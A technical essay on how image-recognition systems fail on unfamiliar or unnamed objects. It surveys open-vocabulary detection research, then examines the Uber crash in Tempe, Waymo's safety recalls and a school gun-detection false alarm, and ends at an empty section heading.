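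SAM 3 also has a direct answer to the softmax problem. It estimates separately whether the named thing is anywhere in the picture and, if so, which regions show it, and multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}_i = p(\text{phrase present}) \times p(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase present})$$

Carion and colleagues trained it with "hard negatives", phrases for things that are not in the picture but are easily confused with something that is. A model trained this way can mark nothing when given the phrase "tank" and a picture of a combine harvester, which the three-class network could not do.

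An empty result correctly answers the user's question but leaves the user unaware that a large unidentified machine is standing in the field.

### The query is a closed list

Miller and colleagues tested what happens when the right class name is missing from a model's options. They ran the model on every picture twice, first with all the class names in the test set and then without the names of anything in the picture, so any answer in the second run was wrong. They then checked whether a threshold on the model's confidence could separate the correct answers of the first run from the wrong answers of the second.

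The score could not reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones for any of the six classifiers tested, including CLIP, on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, which means that roughly 53% to 69% of the wrong answers were accepted too. A stricter threshold, at which 95% of the accepted answers were correct, rejected about nine in ten of the correct answers even for the best classifier.

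Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in seven detectors, which they ran on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled categories. When the names of the objects in a picture were removed from the list given to the detectors, they still produced between about 20 and 300 wrong detections per picture. Most had low confidence, but a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections also kept so many wrong ones that, at best, about one in five detections was correct.

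Softmax scores separated CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones better than raw cosine similarity did, with an AUROC of 79.7% compared with 72.2%. The term $b(x)$ may be part of the reason, since softmax cancels it and a threshold on the cosine does not.

A longer list of words covers more objects, but every extra phrase is another opportunity for a wrong match. Miller and colleagues lengthened the list with classes from WordNet, a large database of word meanings, choosing ones that were related to the ImageNet classes but not too closely. Accuracy fell, and so did the ability to reject unknown objects. Adding "combine harvester" fixes the result for one photograph in the earlier example, but a user who cannot foresee what will turn up would have to add thousands of phrases, and some of them would outscore "tank" on pictures of real tanks.

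Researchers also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" to attract objects that match nothing else. With 2,500 of these words, a classifier called ImageBind made 22,872 errors on unknown objects, down from 50,000, but its accuracy on known ones dropped from 76.8% to 68.4%. In the most extreme case, adding a hundred random embeddings to a detector called Detic eliminated all its errors on unknown objects, but left only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections.

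These experiments used models from about 2021 to 2023, and training on hard negatives should prevent some of the errors. A detector that judges each phrase separately can avoid giving an object the wrong name, but it will still find only the objects that someone thought to include in the query.

### Detecting what nobody asked for

*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports both familiar failures in open-vocabulary detectors, which mislabel unknown objects that resemble a known class and miss those that resemble none. To reduce the misses, the method adds an artificial embedding for "unknown" to the shared space, placed according to the positions of the known classes. To reduce the mislabelling, it trains the detector to give objects of the same class similar embeddings, so that an unknown object that merely resembles the class is easier to distinguish.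 The detector can then learn the new objects as additional classes. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on standard tests and on driving scenes.

Su and colleagues take a similar approach. Their detector models the phrases for each known class as a cloud of points and uses a point from the outskirts as its embedding for "unknown". It has no pictures of unknown objects to train on, so it substitutes the training regions it is most uncertain about. Training then pushes these away from the dense clusters that the known classes form. The method assumes that unknown objects lie in the gaps between known ones, which would not hold for the overlapping dogs and cats of the previous section.

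In a test with five unnamed categories, the detector found 56.4% of the unnamed objects and marked them as unknown, against 47.7% for the best competing method. A larger version of the network raised this to 74.5%. With forty unnamed categories, the smaller version found 27.6%, against 22.8% for the competing method, leaving nearly three-quarters of the unnamed objects unmarked. Average precision on these objects was only about 10% in both tests.

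The result is also sensitive to the method's settings, one of which controls how smoothly it estimates the density of the known classes. Su and colleagues set this to 0.8, which gave the best accuracy on named classes. At 0.9 the detector would have found 73% of the unnamed objects, and at 0.3 it would have found 0.3%. An engineer without examples of the unknown objects could not measure this effect on them.

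### Recognising 560 unusual concepts

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise unusual objects when given the right name, whereas the studies so far withhold the names of ordinary objects. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, contains 560 phrases in seven categories. The full set of 30,752 pictures excludes anything too close to common categories, and a hard subset has 14,285. The 37 models tested recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the pictures in the full set and between 0.5% and 59.6% in the hard subset.

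The averages over all 37 models differ widely by category:

| Category | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Things that have changed over time | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Synthetic or fictional things | 84.1% | 68.9% |
| Culturally specific things | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| Fine distinctions and textures | 57.4% | 24.6% |
| Unusual surroundings | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% |
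| Text that conflicts with the picture | 79.0% | 53.5% |

The models did best on fictional things, perhaps because people post so many captioned pictures of them. Leaving out the last three categories, which mostly concern conditions rather than new kinds of object, they did worst on things that have changed over time and things that differ only in detail from something familiar. A newly modified weapon could belong to both of these categories.

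In this test, a benchmark picture counts as recognised if its similarity to its own phrase exceeds a threshold, which is set separately for each model. To set it, Luo and colleagues took 2,000 ordinary pictures, including handwritten digits and pets, and recorded each one's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases. They chose the threshold so that about 95% of these pictures fell below it. The test does not check whether another phrase would have scored higher. With a threshold of 0.29, a picture that scores 0.32 for its own phrase and 0.35 for a wrong one passes, although the model would have named it wrongly. A picture that scores 0.27 for its own phrase and less for every other one fails, although the model would have named it correctly. The threshold also applies to raw cosines, which are not strictly comparable between pictures. The percentages are therefore not accuracy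 rates, and a model that scores 60% may name more or fewer than 60% of the pictures correctly.

Another weakness of the hard subset is that it may contain mislabelled pictures. Luo and colleagues used a 2021 CLIP model to select the pictures least similar to their phrases, and a picture can score low because it is difficult or because it doesn't show what its phrase describes. They had removed unusable files by hand but kept the ordinary errors of web search, expecting the automatic filters to catch them. If some mislabelled pictures survived, this selection would have concentrated them in the hard subset. All 37 models scored worse there, which may partly reflect these errors rather than the models' ability to recognise objects. Selecting pictures with an old CLIP model also puts similar models at a disadvantage. The five entries from 2021, all versions of OpenAI's CLIP, lost 39 percentage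 points on average between the full set and the hard subset, while later groups lost 20 to 25.

Image generators made just over half of the pictures in the full set and 38% of those in the hard subset. The CLIP model used for selection scored the generated pictures, on average, as better matches for their phrases than the web pictures. A generator starts from the phrase, so it tends to produce a typical view of the thing named, while real photographs of rare objects often show less typical views.

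Luo and colleagues also conclude that later models do not necessarily recognise more. On the hard subset, the average for each release year from 2021 to 2025 was 22.8%, 48.4%, 41.1%, 51.4% and 52.4%. But the averages for different years cover different families of models. All three entries from 2024 belong to one family and all four from 2025 to another. The dip in 2023 is largely due to two models trained on deliberately small amounts of data, one of which produced the minimum of 1.3%. Without those two, the 2023 average is 46.2%, about two points below 2022. In Google's SigLIP family, the newer version scored 52.4%, against 44.9% for the older one, and was better in all seven categories. Yet the best model overall, EVA02-L/14, dates from 2023, so progress among models of this type has been slow.

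All 37 models turn pictures and phrases into embeddings and compare the two. None is a conversational model that answers questions about a picture, so the study gives no evidence about how large multimodal assistants would do on the same 560 concepts.

### What conversational models miss

A user can ask a conversational model what is in a picture without supplying a list of phrases, and the model can draw on its whole vocabulary to answer. This removes the closed list of earlier detectors, at least in form, but the model can still overlook an object or name the wrong one.

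Lin and colleagues tested ten such models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.2 Vision. Their benchmark uses common categories, such as those in street scenes, but the object has little to do with the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form. Most of these are known objects in new conditions. Lin and colleagues avoided new categories because the makers of most leading models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot verify that a category is absent from it.

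To find such cases, Lin and colleagues used two older image-text models. Each model flagged an object if it gave the object's own name a very low score, or a lower score than some other name. The researchers put objects that only one model flagged into an easier group, and those that both flagged into a harder one. They then asked the conversational model two separate questions about each object, whether the picture contained it and whether the picture did not contain it, so always answering "yes" would earn only 50%.

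GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the questions correctly for ordinary objects, 73.4% in the easier group and 65.1% in the harder one. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.1% for ordinary objects to 63.5% in the harder group. The errors were often omissions. GPT-4o reported 96% of the ordinary objects but only 71% of those in the harder group, and a smaller open model, LLaVA-NeXT, reported 41%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder group to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

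Some of the objects in the harder group are probably small or peripheral, so the drop may reflect poor visibility as much as unfamiliarity. All ten models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The type of error still matters, because a model can be good at recognising a category and still miss an example that appears in the wrong place.

Roboflow100-VL tests models on categories they have seldom seen. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues assembled it in 2025 from 100 collections of labelled pictures, many from specialised fields such as medical imaging. They found that Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, and Qwen2.5-VL, a conversational model, scored below 2% on the hardest medical collections when given only the names of the categories. Both models are good at finding cars and pedestrians. An assistant like Qwen certainly has medical terms in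 its vocabulary, so a model can have the word for an object without being able to find that object in a picture.

### Frequency in the training data

A likely explanation is that these models recognise what they have seen often. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues examined this in a 2024 paper called *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They estimated how many times each of about 4,000 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned pictures, and compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in step with the logarithm of the count:

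$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples of the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between models and tests. Suppose a model is 30% accurate on a concept with 100 examples, and each tenfold increase in examples adds 15 percentage points. The model then needs 1,000 examples to reach 45% and 10,000 to reach 60%. The relationship also held on artificial pictures, and after Udandarao and colleagues controlled for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures. Most concepts are rare online, so collecting more data from the internet improves accuracy on them slowly.

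The results of Luo and colleagues fit this account. Four of their models come from DataComp, a project that trained networks at four scales, each with about ten times as many training examples as the last. From smallest to largest, they recognised 1.3%, 25.1%, 69.1% and 79.4% of the full set. The two larger models also divide each picture into smaller squares, which helps, but that change added only about nine points in OpenAI's models. Most of the 44-point jump between the second and third scales must therefore have another cause, most likely the amount of data. The comparison is based on the total number of training examples, not the number for each concept, so it supports the frequency explanation but does not prove it.

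Secret equipment is the extreme case. If no photograph of a new missile launcher has ever been published, nothing in the shared space links its designation to its appearance, so a user who types in the designation should expect results little better than chance. Equipment shown once at a parade is hardly easier to recognise. A larger model trained on the same internet data would not help, because $n$ would still be close to zero.

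The model may well still find the launcher if the query is "military truck" or "vehicle carrying large tubes". The launcher probably has wheels or tracks, a cab and some tubes, all of which the model has seen thousands of times, and at that level of description it is only a new example of a known class. The model is much less likely to tell it from an older launcher or a civilian vehicle of similar shape. Fine distinctions were the weakest category in the hard subset of OODConceptBench, and SAM 3 also has an acknowledged weakness with specialised terms from outside its training domains. A user who relies on general descriptions will therefore find more new objects but have more trouble excluding harmless ones that fit the same words.

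### Learning from a few examples

Someone who has even one picture of the new object does not need its name. SAM 3 accepts a box drawn around an example and searches for everything similar in the same picture. The user can add more boxes, including negative ones around objects the model marked by mistake. Carion and colleagues recommend this method for rare concepts. The user must already have noticed the object, which may be the hard part in a live system.

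Another method is to train a small classifier on the embeddings of a few labelled pictures while leaving the large network unchanged. Luo and colleagues did this with CLIP to see whether their benchmark pictures could be told apart from pictures of common things, a task on which guessing gives 50%:

| Examples of each kind | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 77.9% | 76.2% |
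| 10 | 83.9% | 82.3% |
| 30 | 88.7% | 86.7% |

The first ten examples bring most of the improvement. The same CLIP model had recognised only 15% of the hard subset from the phrases, so its embeddings evidently contain information about these pictures that a phrase does not retrieve. However, the task is easier than it sounds, because the classifier had to separate a category of unusual pictures from ordinary ones rather than distinguish one unusual object from its nearest relatives. It could also have used incidental differences, such as the look of generated pictures.

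Detection from a few examples is harder, but it is also improving quickly. Roboflow100-VL argues that users should give a model a few pictures and a written description of what counts, as they would a new human annotator. In a 2025 competition held by the same team, the winning entry beat the team's baseline by about 17 points of average precision. For military equipment, the variety of the pictures may matter more than their number. Ten frames from one parade show the vehicle clean, in daylight and from the side of the road, so a detector trained on them could miss it under netting or from above.

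### Sorting unknown objects into new categories

Software can try to sort unknown objects into groups even if nobody has labelled any examples of them. Researchers call this category discovery. In the version that Vaze and colleagues describe in *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022), the system receives some labelled pictures of known classes and a larger unlabelled set containing both known and new classes. It learns features that place similar pictures close together, then divides the unlabelled set into clusters while keeping each labelled picture with its class.

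To score the result, the researchers match each cluster to the true class that fits it best, then count the pictures whose cluster matches their true class. The 2022 method correctly placed about two-thirds of the pictures from new classes on a test with 100 classes of ordinary objects, and about half on a test of bird species, which differ only in detail. Later methods have raised these figures, but closely related classes are still harder to sort.

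A cluster also needs many members before it stands out. A system that has recorded several hundred sightings of an unfamiliar drone might separate them from birds and known drones, and an analyst could then name the group after looking at a few pictures. The first sighting is only one point, so clustering cannot show whether it belongs to a new category or is an odd picture of a known one.

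## Driverless cars and the objects they cannot name

A driverless car often has only a few seconds to respond to an object in the road, whether or not its software can name it. The best-documented failure to respond in time is a 2018 crash, the first in which a car under computer control killed a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Uber's software was driving at about 45 mph, and the operator who was meant to supervise it was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated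 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The software then kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
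| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software used an object's label to predict its path. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. That left a single position, which is not enough to calculate a speed, so the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

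Unlike the closed-set classifiers in the earlier sections, this software could label an object "other" instead of assigning it to a known class. But Uber's engineers had programmed it to treat every "other" object as stationary and to disregard it unless it was already in the car's path. The software therefore responded less cautiously to unidentified objects than to identified ones.

Even if the software had labelled Herzberg correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a destination only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

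A simple forecast needs no label:

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau\, v(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the object's position now, $v(t)$ is its velocity, estimated from its recent positions, and $\hat{x}(t+\tau)$ is its expected position $\tau$ seconds later. If a person 5 metres to the side of the car's path walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the predicted time for her to reach it is about 3.6 seconds, whether the software classifies her as a person or a bicycle.

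The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the design called only for an alarm and a gradual slowdown.

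The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what braking could have achieved. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. At the deceleration that the police considered possible on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it would cover before the brakes took effect. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her at a much lower speed. At 2.5 seconds before impact, three seconds after the sensors had detected her, the car was about 48 metres away. Even within Uber's limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes took effect.

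The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfectly working sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

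Uber later changed its software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

### Obstacles without names

A car can also detect obstacles by their geometry alone. Lidar and radar measure where something solid reflects their signal, which works equally well for a sofa, a fallen tree or a vehicle no engineer has seen. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, without needing to know what it is or where it was before. But it cannot directly measure movement across its beam, such as Herzberg's as she crossed the road.

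An occupancy grid combines distance measurements into a map. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the idea in the 1980s for robots with sonar. The software divides the surroundings into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A laser pulse that returns from 30 metres away is evidence that the cell at 30 metres is occupied and that the cells in front of it are empty. The pulse provides no information about cells farther away.

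Each measurement updates the odds for a cell:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the cell is occupied, and $q$ is the probability that the new measurement alone would give, starting from 50%. Suppose a reflection from a cell gives a $q$ of 70% and a pulse that passes through gives 40%. Three reflections raise the probability from 50% to 93%. One pulse passing through then lowers it to 89%, so a single stray measurement doesn't erase the obstacle. The planning software steers around cells above a chosen probability, or slows down and stops if it cannot.

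The same arithmetic can make the software miss a thin chain hung across a driveway. If only one pulse in five hits the chain and the rest pass above or below it, more measurements lower the estimated probability of an obstacle, from 50% to 32% after five pulses and to 18% after ten. Distance makes this worse because the beams spread out. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a chain could hang between them.

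Small debris is also difficult to detect because the road itself reflects laser pulses, so the software has to ignore reflections close to the ground. If it ignores everything below 15 centimetres, it will miss a brick. With a much lower limit, it would mistake bumps and slopes for obstacles.

A car that relies only on the grid will also brake for harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam, when they fill cells as a rock does. To avoid this, the software has to recognise what the object is. An engineer can limit the damage from a wrong label by treating every occupied cell as an obstacle unless there is strong evidence that the object is harmless. The car then treats unfamiliar objects cautiously by default, which is the reverse of Uber's rule for "other".

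A driverless car also needs a rule for cells hidden from its sensors. In January 2026 a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation. It said that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and that Waymo had reported minor injuries. No sensor on the car could have measured the child's position through the SUV. A cautious design would limit the car's speed because someone might emerge from the hidden area.

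Neural networks can also estimate from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and Tesla presented such a system in 2022. These networks do not need to name an object, but they learn from examples what occupied space looks like, so an unfamiliar shape can cause errors that would not affect a direct measurement of distance.

### Unknown objects in camera pictures

Researchers also test whether a camera can pick out an unknown object on the road. The usual method gives every pixel a score for unfamiliarity, much like the open-set scores for whole images. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark that Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021, has one collection of images with unusual objects, such as animals, anywhere in the scene, and another with obstacles on the road ahead.

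Plain softmax had an average precision, calculated over pixels, of only about 28% on the unusual objects and 16% on the road obstacles. A network trained with outlier exposure, using objects from ordinary photographs as examples of the unknown, reached about 85% on both. Methods published since 2023 have passed 90%. These results are much better than those for near unknowns in ImageNet, partly because a street scene has few known classes and a sofa on the road resembles none of them.

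Pixel scores can make a detector look better than it is. A cow close to the camera covers thousands of pixels and a distant brick only a few, so a method can miss the brick and still score well. Low error rates can also be misleading. On the road obstacles, the network that reached 85% wrongly flagged about 0.75% of ordinary pixels when its threshold was set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. In a picture with 500,000 pixels of road, this is 3,750 pixels, enough to form a false obstacle about 60 pixels square. A car processes many pictures every second, so it needs to check such an alarm against later pictures or lidar before it brakes hard.

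### Stopping when in doubt

A driverless car that cannot identify an object ahead can usually slow down or stop. This causes a short delay and usually keeps the passengers safe. Many other machines have no such low-risk default. When an air-defence system tracks an unidentified aircraft, for example, people may die whether the crew shoots or holds fire.

Chow's rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer also applies to braking, if stopping is treated as the refusal and a collision as the wrong label. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a stop that would prevent it, the car should stop for anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real hazard. On a freeway, where the driver behind may be travelling at 70 mph, a sudden stop might do fifty times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 5%. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to avoid the harm from false alarms,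 but it applied equally when the hazard was real.

Stopping is also less effective at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car decelerating at a steady 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. After the crash, Uber resumed its tests at no more than 25 mph. It told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at that speed, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

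### Waymo's recalls

Waymo now operates more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. When it finds a safety defect, it must file a recall with NHTSA, even though it owns the cars and can usually repair them with a software update. Six recalls from 2025 and 2026 concern objects or situations that its software handled wrongly:

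| Subject | Filed | Vehicles | Did the car detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates | May 2025 | 1,212 | Unclear |
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes |
| Flooded lanes | May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes |
| Freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | Not always |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Unclear |
| Police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes, then lost sight of the officer |

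The recall over chains and gates comes closest to a failure of detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, but did not say how many resulted from each problem. An occupancy grid can easily miss a chain, but a gate is often large and solid, so poor detection may not explain all the collisions.

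The school-bus cases are clearer, because the cars had detected and recognised the bus. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, as children may be crossing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on before the lights were off. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction, and the rule against obstructing the bus overrode the duty to stay stopped.

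Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025, but the violations continued. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to investigate in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating, after incidents in Austin in January 2026.

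On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down was not a safe response to deep water, and better detection would not have helped because the software had already flagged the danger. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted when and where its cars may operate if roads like this one might flood.

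Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes driverless cars entering construction zones. In six events in Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says its software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. An occupancy grid would correctly have marked the gaps between the cones as empty, because they were wide enough to drive through. To stay out of the lane, the software has to recognise that, by convention, a row of cones means the lane is closed.

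Waymo updated the software in June 2026 and returned to the freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents, none of which caused collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. At the time of the November recall, Waymo was still working on a permanent repair.

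The recall over police officers follows a collision at an intersection. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop, and that it moved off when passing traffic hid him and the intersection looked clear. If this is accurate, Waymo's software stopped acting on an order when it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed.

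### Situations nobody has listed

The car in Tempe reported no faults in its sensors or systems. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with dangers of this kind, which arise from limitations in a system's design or performance rather than from a broken part.

The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can analyse and test known hazardous situations one by one, but they have to search for unknown ones by varying simulations, driving long distances on real roads and monitoring cars already in service. When they find a new hazard, they can change the design or keep the car out of places where the hazard occurs. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not proof that no unknown hazards remain, which nobody could provide.

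Uber and Waymo both ran cars on public roads with software limitations they knew about. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but its software made no allowance for them. Waymo says it had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024, but the improved software did not reach the whole fleet until that December.

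Developers can estimate how often new kinds of situation will still turn up by using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of unusual encounters recorded so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and 300 kinds have occurred only once, the next encounter has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in similar conditions, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

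Another approach is to measure harm directly, but this takes a very large number of miles. If a car drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the developers can be 95% confident that its true rate per mile is below

$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation assumes that the car does not change during those miles. Waymo's school-bus failure came with a software update, so miles driven before August 2025 could not have revealed it.

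### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers.

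Waymo calculated these figures itself, from its federal crash reports and police data on human drivers in the same areas. Because people do not report every minor crash, the company raised the human figure for injury crashes by 32%, according to Clubic. The comparison excludes freeways, includes almost no driving in snow and, according to Auto.cz, cannot account for differences such as the time of day. Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the gap mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

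An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the rate of police-reported crashes varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

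These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the city driving studied. They do not separately measure how the cars handle unknown objects. Such encounters are rare enough that a car could handle them badly and still do well overall. None of the 16 collisions with chains and gates would have counted as an injury crash. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 hit nothing, and Waymo's comparison excludes those roads.

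## Gun-detection cameras in schools

A false alarm from a gun-detection camera may bring armed police to a school, whereas a driverless car that stops for a harmless object delays its passengers by a few seconds.

Several US companies sell software that searches images from a school's existing security cameras for firearms. One of them, Omnilert, used to specialise in emergency alerts. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of schools had its products. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Omnilert's gun detector in 2023 and has had it in every school since spring 2024.

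### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old called Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and about twenty minutes later police pointed their guns at him and handcuffed him. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

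| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a member of the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first patrol officer arrives |

According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image before the school system received the alert. They thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it with a short video. The alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The school system's safety officials were responsible for confirming or cancelling it, while the principal received it only for information.

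Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that colleagues had cancelled eleven minutes earlier. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation also came by text, but the inspector general noted that someone zooming in on the picture on a phone could miss it. The principal saw the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

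The four students sued in November 2026. Their lawyers give a different account of the principal's role, and one says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on this yet.

The message also changed as people passed it on. Omnilert had asked for a review of a possible gun, but the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

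It is still unclear what the software reacted to. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and not to the bag itself. The students say in their complaint that the bag triggered the alert, and that the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

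### How a camera finds a gun

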